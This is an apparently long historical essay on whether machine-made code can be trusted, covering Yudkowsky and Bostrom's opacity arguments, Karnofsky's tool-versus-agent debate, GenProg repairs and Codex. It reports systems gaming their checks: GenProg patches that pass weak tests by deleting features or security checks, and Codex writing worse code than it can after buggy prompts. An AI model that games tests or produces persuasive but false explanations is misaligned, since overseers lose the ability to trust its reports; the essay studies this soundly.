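Yudkowsky (2008) returned to the subject in a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, writing that evolutionary programming usually gives people code that does what they ask under the conditions they tested, but that the code "may also do something else on the side." Ofria's organisms are an example, since they copied themselves slowly during the test and quickly everywhere else. The AI Yudkowsky had in mind would rewrite itself repeatedly and would have to keep exactly the same aim each time. He considered evolution unsuited to this, however powerful it became, because it doesn't preserve the aim precisely.

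In the same passage he objected to neural networks for a different reason, which was that their users have no idea how the networks reach decisions. His complaint about evolved programs was that they were imprecise. Clearer names and layout would not fix that, although they might help somebody notice the extra behaviour.

Yudkowsky also feared that the field would commit itself to these methods before anyone had solved their problems. Researchers had spent decades improving them without thinking about long-term safety. He compared this to the Y2K problem, which was expensive to fix because earlier programmers had not foreseen what later systems would need. In the worst case, people would have a full set of powerful techniques for building AI but would have to redo thirty years of work to build it safely.

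### The rejected mortgage applicant

The same objections apply to much less ambitious software. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend mortgage applications for approval. A rejected applicant sues the bank for racial discrimination. The bank replies that this is impossible because the program is not given applicants' race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when somebody submits ten applications that human judges consider equally good, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

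Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if a program that judges applicants is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it reaches its decisions. If it is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of explicit questions, an auditor can read the questions and might discover that the program uses the addresses of applicants who were born in, or used to live in, very poor areas.

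The ten applications showed that the program discriminated, but explaining and fixing the discrimination required reading the program. The specification was also poor. The bank had required that the program not use race as an input, but a program can meet that requirement and still fail to treat applicants of different races alike, which is what matters. A readable program would have helped a good deal here, since an auditor who saw questions about old addresses would have had a reason to suspect the specification.

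Bostrom and Yudkowsky were less confident that the person who is supposed to step in when a program goes wrong would do so. An official who can override an AI system will take the blame if the override turns out badly. It is safer for the official to leave the decision alone and blame the AI.

### The argument, premise by premise

None of these works sets out the whole case as a list, but their points fit together as follows.

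| | Premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A search keeps the programs that score best. | Neither opacity nor underspecification, since this is how search works |
| 2 | The score covers only part of what people want. | Underspecification |
| 3 | The search does nothing to protect the rest, and losing some of it may raise the score. | Underspecification |
| 4 | Over many rounds, a small chance of loss becomes a large one. | Underspecification |
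| 5 | People cannot find the loss by reading the program. | Opacity |
| 6 | Further tests cannot rule the loss out, because they cover only some situations. | Underspecification |
| 7 | In a powerful system, one undetected loss could do irreparable harm. | Neither, since this concerns the stakes |

The argument's conclusion is that nobody should use search to make powerful systems. Only one premise depends on the code being hard to understand, although most people first notice how strange evolved code is. Hillis's sorting networks show how the argument can fail even for a program that nobody understands. A computer can check such a network completely, so the score can cover everything that matters about its output.

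To illustrate the premise about many rounds, suppose that each round of changes independently has a 99% chance of preserving some untested property. The chance that the property survives 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It falls below half after 69 rounds. The calculation is the same as for Dijkstra's hundred components, except that the risk comes from successive changes to one program instead of from its separate parts.

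Yudkowsky and colleagues considered a far longer series, in which an AI might make a million successive changes to its own code and would have to avoid catastrophe in every one. If each change carried a one-in-a-million risk, the chance of getting through them all would again be about 37%. For a 99% chance, the risk per change would have to be about one in a hundred million.

This calculation assumes that nobody checks the program between rounds. If a reader instead examines every change and rejects nine out of ten of those that destroy the property, the risk of losing it falls to about one in a thousand per round, and the property has about a 90% chance of surviving 100 rounds. Even an imperfect reader makes a great difference, provided that the code is clear enough to read and the reader keeps looking for this property. Opacity therefore matters more than its single place in the table suggests,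 because it removes one of the few ways to stop the losses from adding up.

### Objections from Goertzel and Yampolskiy

The 99% in that calculation is invented, and a critic can fairly ask whether such losses are likely in practice. Goertzel (2015), a review of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, makes a similar complaint about the wider case for AI danger. Ben Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI himself and had praised *Creating Friendly AI* when it came out. He thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky's arguments had some logical basis, but that people often discussed them as if they showed that a disaster was likely, when they showed only that it was possible.

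A fair criticism of the case against search-made code is that its evidence doesn't establish how often selection erases an untested property. The chess tournament shows only that this can happen, and the stories from digital evolution were hand-picked. But when one failure could do irreparable harm, people may reasonably want evidence that the risk is low before they go ahead.

Goertzel also objected that Bostrom and Yudkowsky treated the dangers of AI that maximises a reward as dangers of AI in general. He preferred David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas's account of intelligence as something that organises itself and keeps developing along with a complex environment. Such a system might not have a fixed score to exploit, but an overseer would have less to check it against, since nobody would have stated in advance what it was supposed to become.

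Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, raised a more basic doubt about whether evolution could produce software worth worrying about. On 1 April 2016 he joked online that Google was laying off programmers because evolving neural networks would do their work, and several journalists asked him for interviews. This made him wonder why people did not evolve software. In 2018 he reviewed the field and found no case of anyone evolving nontrivial software from scratch without human help. He counted a program as nontrivial if an average experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

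Most of the successes Yampolskiy found were improved solutions to particular problems, or formulas without loops or memory. One system, which its creators advertised as an "AI programmer", needed 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". Yampolskiy concluded that the search was too large for the available computing power. He also considered another explanation, that a score covering everything a complex program must do could be as complicated as the program itself. Parnas had made a similar argument about automatic programming in 1985.

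Ten years after Yudkowsky's chapter, evolution had not produced the kind of software he warned about. This weakens the practical warning against evolved programs, but it has no bearing on neural networks, which were in wide use by then and also come from a search. Their training repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers to improve a score.

### A person who looks before using the answer

Even if nobody can guarantee what a search will produce, it may be enough for a person to look at the result before using it. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed something like this in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. A discussion post titled *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reprints that part of the critique.

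Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. The driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both first use their data to calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user, along with its likely effects and some alternatives. Karnofsky thought programmers could nearly always separate these steps in the code and leave out the instruction to act. Such a tool would also have no reason to deceive anyone, because it would be programmed to display what it had calculated, not to bring about a particular result.

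*Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. A person can easily choose between them, but only because each has a short and honest description.

Yudkowsky replied that the answers people most wanted from a powerful AI would be hard to check. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a player should move a pawn, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, no human can work out unaided whether the protein will fold as predicted. A search limited to plans that people can understand can still return a bad one. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way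 to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that death is certain and close, and the patient commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost.

That example depends on what the search scores. Answers that alarm or flatter the user can score well if the search scores each answer by how hearing it affects the user. But if it scores each plan by what would happen if somebody carried it out, a persuasive description doesn't raise the score, and much of Karnofsky's case still holds. The user may still overlook a harmful side effect, but the search has not selected the wording to hide it.

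Yudkowsky also disputed that most software works like Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the user decide. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their stability controls without asking anyone, because waiting for a person would be too slow. But he conceded that he had not made much progress toward specifying what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

Bostrom's 2014 book argued that a tool that searches for solutions to hard problems may find one that meets the user's stated criterion in a way the user never intended, as Thompson's evolved circuit did by exploiting quirks of its chip. If the search is sophisticated enough, it may also plan its own work, for example by seeking more computing power, and so begin to behave like an agent. Reviewing the final solution would not prevent harm done during the search.

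A program is especially awkward to review before use. Someone can read every symbol of Koza's spiral formula and still not know what it will return for a new point, whereas a driver can look at a route and see roughly what following it will involve. Approving a program also lets it act, and it may run thousands of times on inputs the reviewer never saw. Karnofsky's safeguard therefore works for machine-written code only if the reviewer can understand the code, has time to do so and, unlike Bostrom and Yudkowsky's official, doesn't suffer for rejecting it.

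Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI could consist of many narrow services, just as Google Translate and AlphaGo were separate programs. Each would turn inputs into outputs without needing goals of its own. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists ways a system that only answers questions could still cause trouble, such as steering its users towards easy questions or influencing the world to make events easier to predict.

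### Flint on search and design

In *Search versus design*, Alex Flint (2020) explained why search-made programs are hard to review by comparing them with the things engineers build. In Flint's terms, search produces only an artefact that scores well, while design produces an artefact together with a simple and accurate story about how it works. For example, people can use a database by thinking about rows and tables, without knowing how the computer arranges its memory. Flint considered a story accurate if a person could treat the artefact as if it were as simple as the story without being harmed or unpleasantly surprised.

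Flint argued that programmers typically alternate between writing code that works and dividing it into parts that each have a short description. Someone who doubts a description can check it by examining that part, and can check the smaller parts inside it the same way. A search doesn't need these divisions because it proceeds by trial and error. Since the vast majority of valid Python programs are tangled messes, a search that doesn't select for clarity will almost certainly find a tangled one. This conclusion assumes that the search is not biased toward the kind of code people write, which was true of random mutation but need not be true of every method.

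Flint illustrated the problem with the example of a neural network trained to sort whole numbers, where a single mistake would kill many people. Conditions are ideal for testing, because everybody agrees on what a sorted list is and a computer can generate unlimited examples. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not trust it, because the tests only cover lists up to some length and numbers up to some size, and nobody knows how the network behaves beyond those limits. To become confident, Flint would take the network apart, write down what each piece does, and decide whether the pieces add up to a correct sorting method. Aviation regulators similarly want the manufacturer's account of each subsystem, as well as test flight results, when they approve an aircraft.

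Flint therefore wanted researchers to automate design, so that it could benefit from large amounts of computing power as search did. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to a related post, doubted that "design" was yet a method anyone could follow, since no hand-designed AI could compete with AI produced by search. But he thought this might change once AI systems did the designing. Another commenter, who had been working on an AI design with a readable, hand-written learning algorithm, reported that all the main safety problems were still very hard. Someone who understands how a system learns may still not know what it will have learned after reading a book.

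Flint thought it was not enough to explain a model after building it, and agreed with the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin that such an explanation may be optimised to persuade people rather than to describe how the model works. Flint wanted builders to produce the model and its instruction manual together, and to limit the model to forms for which a true and understandable manual exists.

In the related post, also from 2020, Flint used an argument from Christiano to explain why it is hard to train a machine to write such a manual. In the example, people have machine learning but have never discovered Newton's laws. They train a network to predict the positions of the planets very accurately, then train it to explain why the planets move as they do. They can check its predictions against the sky, but they can't check its explanation because they don't know the laws of gravity. They can only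 reward explanations that are short and seem plausible, so the training selects for explanations that people find convincing, whether or not they are true.

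## Automatic bug repair and the dispute over alien code, 2009 to 2020

Most of the warnings in the previous section were about programs that nobody had built yet. Software engineers met a smaller version of the problem in 2009, when Westley Weimer and colleagues introduced GenProg, the bug-fixing system that produced the empty-list sorter described earlier. Its fixes, called patches, were usually short, but they went into code that people had written and would have to maintain. Engineers soon disagreed about whether a patch that passes its tests also has to look like something a person would write.

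### How GenProg evolves a patch

GenProg starts with a faulty program and a test suite. At least one test fails because of the bug, and the others pass and protect behaviour that already works. GenProg then searches for a version of the program that passes every test.

A large program has too many places to try changing them all, so GenProg first estimates where the bug is. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2013) describe the method in *Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches* and use it in their own rival system. GenProg records which statements run during each test. A statement that runs only in failing tests gets a weight of 1, one that runs in both failing and passing tests gets 0.1, and the rest get 0. The weight is the chance that the search will edit that statement in a given generation.

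GenProg then deletes the statement, inserts another one after it, or replaces it. It takes the new statements from elsewhere in the same program. The usual genetic programming loop runs, scoring each version by the number of tests it passes, until one version passes them all.

Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues (2012) reported in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs for $8 each. For comparison, they put the average time to fix a security-critical error at 28 days.

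### What the repairs actually did

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, downloaded GenProg's 414 patches, which included several for many of the bugs, and ran the tests again. Only 110 were plausible, meaning that they gave correct output for every input in the test suite. The other 304 gave wrong output for at least one input, although they had supposedly passed the same tests.

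The fault lay in the code that ran the tests. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, so it could pass them with any output. For the programming language PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version. A bad enough patch could crash the script, and GenProg's check counted some crashes as successes.

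Only 5 of the 110 plausible patches, the ones that did pass the tests, were correct, and these covered 2 of the 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues also found that 104 of the 110 were equivalent to a single deletion, which either removed some code or made a function stop early.

Deletion worked so often because the tests had gaps. Typically, one test exposed a fault in some feature and no other test used that feature, so removing the feature was the easiest way to pass. One bug in libtiff was a badly written check for numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

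Qi and colleagues tested how much the evolutionary search had contributed by building Kali, a much simpler system that can only remove functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg.

They also improved GenProg's tests by repairing the test scripts and adding a test to expose each bad patch, then repeated the runs that had gone wrong. GenProg produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After two more tests ruled those out, it produced none. One likely reason the better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches is that most of the bugs had only one failing test, so the search could not reward partial progress. GenProg may also have been unable to build the right fix from the changes available to it. A later system could express correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could express only 3 of those patches.

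These results support the underspecification argument much more than the opacity argument. Some of the patches looked complicated, but a deleted safety check is easy to understand. The test suites had been adequate for human programmers, who know what a program is for and want to keep it working. A person repairing the check in libtiff would be unlikely to remove it, so the developers had little reason to write a test that would catch its removal.

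### Templates from human fixes

Two years before Qi and colleagues published their analysis, Kim and colleagues complained that GenProg could produce "nonsensical" patches. In one of their examples, Rhino, a program that runs JavaScript, crashed when it tried to look up an entry at a position outside a list. GenProg's patch replaced the lookup with a default value. The patch passed every test, but Rhino could no longer use the list at that point, even when the position was valid.

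Kim and colleagues thought a system would do better if it imitated people. They looked for recurring kinds of fix in 62,656 human-written patches from one large project, and used these to write ten templates for their own system, PAR. One template finds a statement that would crash if an object were missing and wraps it in a check that the object exists. PAR still searches for a version that passes all the tests, but it changes the program only by applying templates. For the Rhino bug, it kept the lookup and added a check that the position was within the list.

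PAR produced patches that passed the tests for 27 of 119 bugs, and GenProg did so for 16. Kim and colleagues compared how acceptable the patches were for the five bugs that both systems had patched. They showed 17 students and 68 developers three unlabelled patches for each bug, one from a person and one from each system, and asked them to rank the patches as if they were reviewing them. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 3 is worst.

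| Raters | Human patch | PAR | GenProg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1.72 | 1.57 | 2.67 |
| Developers | 1.81 | 1.82 | 2.36 |

Both groups preferred PAR's patches to GenProg's, and neither group's rankings showed a statistically significant difference between PAR's patches and human-written ones. In a larger survey, 168 people compared machine-made patches with human ones for the same bugs and found PAR's patch acceptable in 49% of comparisons and GenProg's in 32%.

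The rankings for the Rhino bug are less reassuring. The students put GenProg's patch last, but the developers, who were more experienced, preferred it to PAR's, with average ranks of 2.00 and 2.40. GenProg's patch removed a working feature that PAR's kept. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers liked the way GenProg's patch supplied a default value.

### Monperrus on alien code

Martin Monperrus, who also worked on automatic repair, thought this kind of study measured the wrong thing. In *A Critical Review of "Automatic Patch Generation Learned from Human-Written Patches"* (2014), he pointed out that none of the raters had worked on the programs they were judging. To know whether a patch is right, a reviewer has to understand the bug report, trace how the fault causes the failure, and consider what else the patch might affect. He doubted that anyone could do this for an unfamiliar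 program in, say, half an hour, and concluded that the raters had judged whether the code "looks good".

He also objected to the goal of making repairs look human-written. Automatic methods work very differently from people, so they often produce surprising code, which he called "alien". "We should not be afraid of alien ways of writing code," he wrote. Requiring automatic methods to imitate people would rule out repairs that nobody had thought of.

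But Monperrus did not think understandability was always unimportant. He argued that it depends on what happens to the patch.

| | Fully automatic repair | Recommended repair |
|---|---|---|
| Style | Anything that works, including alien code | People must be able to understand it |
| Checking | An automated procedure decides | A person decides, after an automated filter |
| Completeness | Must run as it stands | May be partial, with a developer finishing it |
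| Lifetime | May be temporary | Should last |

A repair system might change a running program at night to keep a server from crashing before morning. Nobody needs to read that change if it works and someone later discards it. But if the system adds permanent patches to code that people also maintain, a developer may eventually face a hard bug among several machine-made patches. Monperrus thought such patches needed clear documentation, even if no person had approved them when they were added.

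Monperrus's position depends heavily on the tests. He wanted researchers to stop asking whether patches looked good and to work out what makes a test suite trustworthy enough for automatic repair. Qi and colleagues' results the following year showed how far GenProg's test suites were from that standard. The results suggest that in 2014 few real projects could safely have accepted alien code just because it passed their tests, though they don't refute Monperrus, who had made good tests a condition. Reading a patch could sometimes make up for weak tests. Anyone who knew why Rhino had that list could see that GenProg's patch no longer used it.

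Even a good test suite may allow more than one acceptable patch. Monperrus imagined a bug that occurs when x is 2 and two patches that pass every test. One takes a special action only when x equals 2, and the other takes it whenever x is 2 or less. The first makes the smallest possible change, while the second treats 2 as a boundary, as such numbers often are. His own research group could not agree on which was better. The tests don't cover values below 2, so choosing between the patches would require knowing what the program is for.

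### Can people maintain machine-made patches?

Before this dispute, Fry, Landau and Weimer (2012), in *A Human Study of Patch Maintainability*, had tested more directly how well people understood patched code. They asked factual questions, such as what value a variable would have on a certain line, or what conditions would make the program reach that line. They based these on questions that other researchers had heard programmers ask at work.

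The study covered 32 bugs. Participants saw 50-line extracts containing the original faulty code, a human patch that had lasted, a human patch that developers later withdrew, or a GenProg patch. Some GenProg patches came with automatically generated comments describing what the change did. Human patches came with their author's message, if there was one. Each participant answered questions on 23 extracts without running the code. Fry and colleagues kept the 102 of the 157 participants who scored above a minimum accuracy.

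The type of patch made no statistically significant difference to how often people answered correctly, but it affected how long correct answers took. Compared with the original code, correct answers took 20.9% longer with lasting human patches and 10.6% less time with GenProg patches that had generated comments. Without those comments, GenProg's patches were slightly harder to maintain than human ones. Fry and colleagues did not test human patches with generated comments, so the comments may explain most of the advantage.

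They also treated passing the tests as enough and did not consider whether the patches were correct. Qi and colleagues later objected that there was little point in measuring how well people understood these patches if the study did not reveal that the patches were wrong. They also found the result less surprising given that most GenProg patches only deleted something. Of the 18 GenProg patches in the study, 15 were for PHP and libtiff, the two programs with the worst testing problems.

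In one of Fry and colleagues' own examples, a PHP function for comparing text wrongly treated "abc" and "abcde" as equal. The developers fixed it by deleting three lines. GenProg instead changed `php_trim`, which strips unwanted characters such as spaces from the end of a text. The original version removed each unwanted character it found, but the patched version always removes exactly one character, so it would turn "hello" into "hell". Fry and colleagues considered the two patches equally correct because both had passed the tests. GenProg's patch probably passed because of the flaw in PHP's test script.

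The generated comment on GenProg's patch accurately describes the line as setting the length to the length minus 1, but doesn't indicate that this is a mistake. Compared with the original code, participants were about 6% more accurate on this patch and slightly less accurate on the developers' patch. They could work out what the bad patch did, but the study didn't ask them whether it was correct.

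The study also raised doubts about people's sense of what makes code easy to follow. Participants most often mentioned descriptive names, followed by clear layout and comments. In a statistical model of who answered correctly, names had no predictive power, layout almost none, and the number of comments very little. People's confidence in an answer correlated only weakly (0.18) with whether it was right. Only 20% of answers were correct on one well-commented, neatly laid out extract, compared with 75% on a terse extract with no comments.

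Fry and colleagues didn't compare versions of the same code with different names, and some extracts probably came with harder questions than others, so the result doesn't prove that good names are useless. But it is a reason to be wary of studies that ask programmers how readable or maintainable code seems and never test whether they have understood it.

### The same repair with a different author

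In *Trust in Automated Software Repair*, Ryan, Alarcon and colleagues (2019) tested whether programmers would trust a repair more if they thought a person had made it. They ran the same experiment on 24 student programmers and 24 professionals. Each participant reviewed five repairs, along with test results showing that each repair had worked. GenProg had made all five, but the researchers told half the participants that a programmer called Bill had made them. Some participants saw the code with the removed lines deleted, while others saw those lines kept as comments, which the computer ignores.

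Participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to rely on the repairer, both before and after seeing the repairs.

| Participants | Stated author | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Bill | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| Students | GenProg | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| Professionals | Bill | 3.38 | 1.83 |
| Professionals | GenProg | 2.73 | 2.46 |

Trust in Bill fell sharply in both groups, while trust in GenProg barely changed among students and did not fall significantly among professionals. The students also rated the individual repairs as more trustworthy when they believed GenProg had made them, at 4.87 out of 7 against 3.44. The professionals' ratings of the repairs did not differ significantly. Keeping the old lines visible made no significant difference to either group.

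Ryan and colleagues suggest that people expect a human programmer to write conventional code but don't have firm expectations of a repair program. If this is right, knowing that a machine wrote the code may make reviewers more tolerant of oddities that would worry them in a colleague's work. Since the code was identical, the experiment isolates the effect of the author's name well. But each combination of conditions had only six people, the trust questionnaire was not very reliable, and some participants may not have believed that a person had written Bill's repairs.

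Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, dealt with that last problem by attributing to Bill repairs that people had actually made. The result was the opposite of the earlier one. The 51 programmers who took part rated the human repairs 5.02 out of 7 for trustworthiness and GenProg's 3.95. The estimated chance that a participant would use a repair was 76% for the human ones and 41% for GenProg's. Participants also made more complaints about the clarity of GenProg's changes, and roughly twice as many about their expected performance.

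Because both the author and the code differed, nobody can tell how much of the gap came from GenProg's name and how much from its patches. Alarcon and colleagues attributed the gap to a bias against automated repair, since every repair passed its tests. Given Qi and colleagues' findings, passing the tests is weak evidence that the programmers were being unfair. The patches Alarcon and colleagues chose closely matched ones experts had rated as either correct or merely plausible, so some of the distrust may have been deserved.

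They also varied whether the files had comments at the top, and found no effect on trust. These comments described the whole file and predated the repair, so the result gives little evidence about comments that explain a change, which a reviewer would want most.

Neither experiment can show overreliance, because neither measured whether people trusted correct repairs more than incorrect ones. To measure this, researchers would have to give participants a mix of correct repairs and incorrect ones that still pass the tests, and count how many of each kind they accepted.

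Few studies of automatic repair involved human participants. Winter, Nowack and colleagues (2022), in *Let's Talk With Developers, Not About Developers*, found only 17 among 260 works on the subject, and one of the 17 relied on a single developer. They also describe a survey, *Trust Enhancement Issues in Program Repair* by Noller, Shariffdeen and colleagues (2021), in which most of the 103 participants were willing to review machine-made patches. Test cases, explanations and evidence of correctness seemed likely to increase the participants' trust.

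Companies that adopted automatic repair mostly kept a person in charge. According to *Automated Program Repair What Is It Good For Not Absolutely Nothing* (2024), developers at Facebook and Bloomberg receive the patches as suggestions while debugging. In Monperrus's terms, these systems recommend repairs, so their patches need to be understandable. Developers also need to know the program well enough to notice when a patch has removed something important.

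## Language models begin to write readable code, 2021 and 2022

In 2021 OpenAI described Codex, a language model that wrote short Python functions from descriptions in English. A version of it powered GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report that Codex solved 28.8% of a set of fairly simple problems with a single attempt at each. That score is low by today's standards, but the output looked much like code a programmer would write.

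### Why the code looks human

A language model works on text that software has split into tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. During training, a computer compares these predictions with the token that a person actually wrote, then adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that token more probable. The probability of a whole program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

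P(program) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) · …

To write code, the computer picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the function is finished.

In code that people have published, a word like `year` usually follows `def is_leap_year(`, so the model gives `year` a high probability and `a` a low one. It produces comments, indentation and familiar ways of writing a loop for the same reason.

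A language model's basic training scores code in nearly the opposite way to genetic programming. Renaming `year` to `a` throughout an evolved program doesn't change its score, because the score depends only on what the program computes. In the language model's training, the same renaming changes the score, and what the program computes has no direct effect on it.

The developers' choice of training data made the models' code more like human code. Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public software projects, then removed files that a machine had probably generated or that had very long lines. DeepMind did much the same for AlphaCode, a model for programming contests (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022, *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*).

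How readable the code is therefore depends on whose code the model imitates. Li and colleagues trained AlphaCode further on contest entries, which people write under time pressure. Their example of an AlphaCode solution has single-letter variable names and no comments, and they explain it in a four-step caption.

A model can also imitate comments that make no sense coming from a model. Chen and colleagues trained a second version of Codex to describe what a piece of code is for, partly "for safety reasons". One of its descriptions was "I just found this function online." The researchers graded 1,640 descriptions by hand and found 20.3% correct. Often the model left out an important detail, or relied too much on the function's name and described a task unrelated to the code.

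Readable code is therefore not evidence that the model reasoned as a person would. It isn't entirely uninformative about quality, since code that resembles people's working code is somewhat more likely to work. Chen and colleagues had an improved version of Codex write 100 candidates for each problem. A random candidate passed the tests 37.7% of the time, and the candidate with the most predictable text passed 44.5% of the time. But at least one candidate passed for 77.5% of the problems, so choosing by typical appearance found a working program much less often than running the tests did. (Predictable text is not quite the same as readable text, but both reward familiar names and idioms.)

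### Copilot and genetic programming on the same problems

In *Choose Your Programming Copilot*, Sobania, Briesch and Rothlauf (2021) compared Copilot with genetic programming on two standard sets of beginners' exercises and coding challenges. They gave Copilot an English description of each problem and took the results for genetic programming from earlier papers.

| Problem set | Problems | Solved by Copilot | Solved by genetic programming |
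|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 29 | 24 | 25 |
| 2021 | 25 | 15 | 17 |

The figure of 25 applies to each of the two most successful kinds of genetic programming. The rules for counting a problem as solved favoured genetic programming. Copilot had to succeed with its first suggestion or one of up to ten alternatives, while genetic programming had to succeed in only one published run, and papers typically report 100 runs per problem. But Copilot's training data may have contained solutions to some of the problems.

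Copilot and genetic programming solved similar numbers of problems, but Sobania and colleagues found Copilot's code easy to read, while evolved code was often "bloated and difficult to understand". Copilot also generated code in seconds, whereas genetic programming could take days.

They measured the difference in structure in a later paper, *A Comparison of Large Language Models and Genetic Programming for Program Synthesis* (Sobania, Petke and colleagues, 2024). This time they collected 100 suggestions from Copilot for every problem. Copilot solved 85.2% of the problems at least once, compared with 77.8% for the best form of genetic programming. It succeeded significantly more often than genetic programming on over half of the problems.

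For eight of the problems, the researchers compared the structure of Copilot's programs and evolved Python programs. On Fizz Buzz, a common beginners' exercise, Copilot's programs had a median of about 9 lines and the evolved ones about 30. When the researchers ignored differences in names, only 27.6% of Copilot's programs were distinct, compared with 95.9% of the evolved ones. This gives some support to Monperrus's worry that imitating people rules out solutions nobody has thought of, though many of the distinct evolved programs probably differed only in their padding.

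None of these measures shows directly whether a person can follow a program, and cyclomatic complexity was misleading for a problem that asks for the Scrabble score of a word. Copilot's programs had a higher cyclomatic complexity than the evolved ones. The Copilot program that Sobania and colleagues print compares each letter with "A", then "E", then "I" and so on, and every comparison raises its complexity. It is long-winded, but anyone who knows Scrabble can check it. The evolved example is hard to follow, even though the researchers had supplied it with a list of the letter values. It creates unused variables and repeatedly strips spaces from pieces of text.

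Some of Copilot's readable code was unsafe. In the 2021 comparison, one problem was to evaluate a logical expression such as "T&F". Once the researchers had described the symbols more fully, Copilot produced a neat function that replaced them with their Python equivalents and passed the result to `eval`, which runs text as code. The function gave the right answers, but an attacker who could choose the text might be able to run their own code. Users of genetic programming can easily prevent this by leaving `eval` out of the building blocks for their programs.

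### Two laboratories on readable output

Li and colleagues counted readable output as a safety benefit because people can analyse the code by traditional methods, which makes it "easier to trust" than a neural network that does the task directly. Like Flint, they used the example of sorting, where an algorithm is usually easier to prove correct than a network. They added that people can examine generated code for bias, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky's auditor could with a decision tree.

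Chen and colleagues were more worried about how people would react to such code. They warned that Codex may suggest solutions that "superficially appear correct" but don't do what the user intended, and thought novices would be especially at risk. They also expected that keeping people vigilant would get harder as the models improved.

These positions are compatible because Li and colleagues described what a determined reader could do, while Chen and colleagues were concerned with what an ordinary user would do.

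OpenAI's fuller account of the risks, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022), calls overreliance "falling asleep at the wheel." It warns that developers who let the model write their documentation and comments would miss safety problems they would have noticed while writing these themselves. Khlaaf and colleagues were also less hopeful about traditional methods, because Codex mostly wrote in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Ruby, which they considered poorly suited to formal proof. AlphaCode also wrote half its programs in Python, so readable code could still be hard to prove correct.

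### What buggy prompts did to Codex

Chen and colleagues also tested whether Codex would write worse code than it could. They wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 problems, using ordinary mistakes such as counting one step too far or mistyping a single character. The buggy code usually still ran. They then gave Codex 158 problems. Depending on the condition, the prompt began with three solved examples with bugs, three correct ones, or no examples. The examples never included the problem Codex had to solve.

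Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones.

One would expect this from a model that continues text. In public code, a file with several careless mistakes is likely to contain another, and a larger model is better at picking up such patterns. The model learns bugs from careless programmers by the same process that it learns good names from good ones, and its buggy code need not look worse than its correct code.

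Chen and colleagues called this misalignment, meaning that a model gives an answer the user doesn't want even though it could give a better one and could tell which one the user wants. The results after correct examples are good evidence that Codex could do better. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because Chen and colleagues assumed, without showing it, that a little extra training would teach the model to recognise the instruction. They also considered whether the buggy examples had confused the model because they were unusual, but thought this unlikely because such bugs are common in public code.

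Khlaaf and colleagues included the problem in a sample risk table. They rated the possible harm "critical" and its occurrence probable, a combination that is unacceptable on their scale. Controls such as automatic security checks lowered the rating by one step, but senior managers would still have to decide whether to accept the risk.

Li and colleagues dealt with bad examples differently. They trained AlphaCode on both correct and incorrect contest entries, labelled each one, and always asked for a solution with the "correct" label. They also trained it to tell the two kinds apart. Together, these changes raised one model's success rate from 6.8% to 10.6% when it could write 1,000 candidates per problem, but by less than one percentage point when it could write a million. The method also requires knowing which entries are correct, which is easy in a contest but much harder for ordinary software.

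### What was left of the older argument

Readable output most weakened the claim that people cannot find a fault in a machine-made program by reading it. A programmer who reads Copilot's function for logical expressions can see the call to `eval` and object to it. Readable code therefore makes it possible again for a reviewer to keep small losses from adding up over many rounds, as in the earlier calculation. But reviewers have to read the code, and experiments have to test how well they do it.

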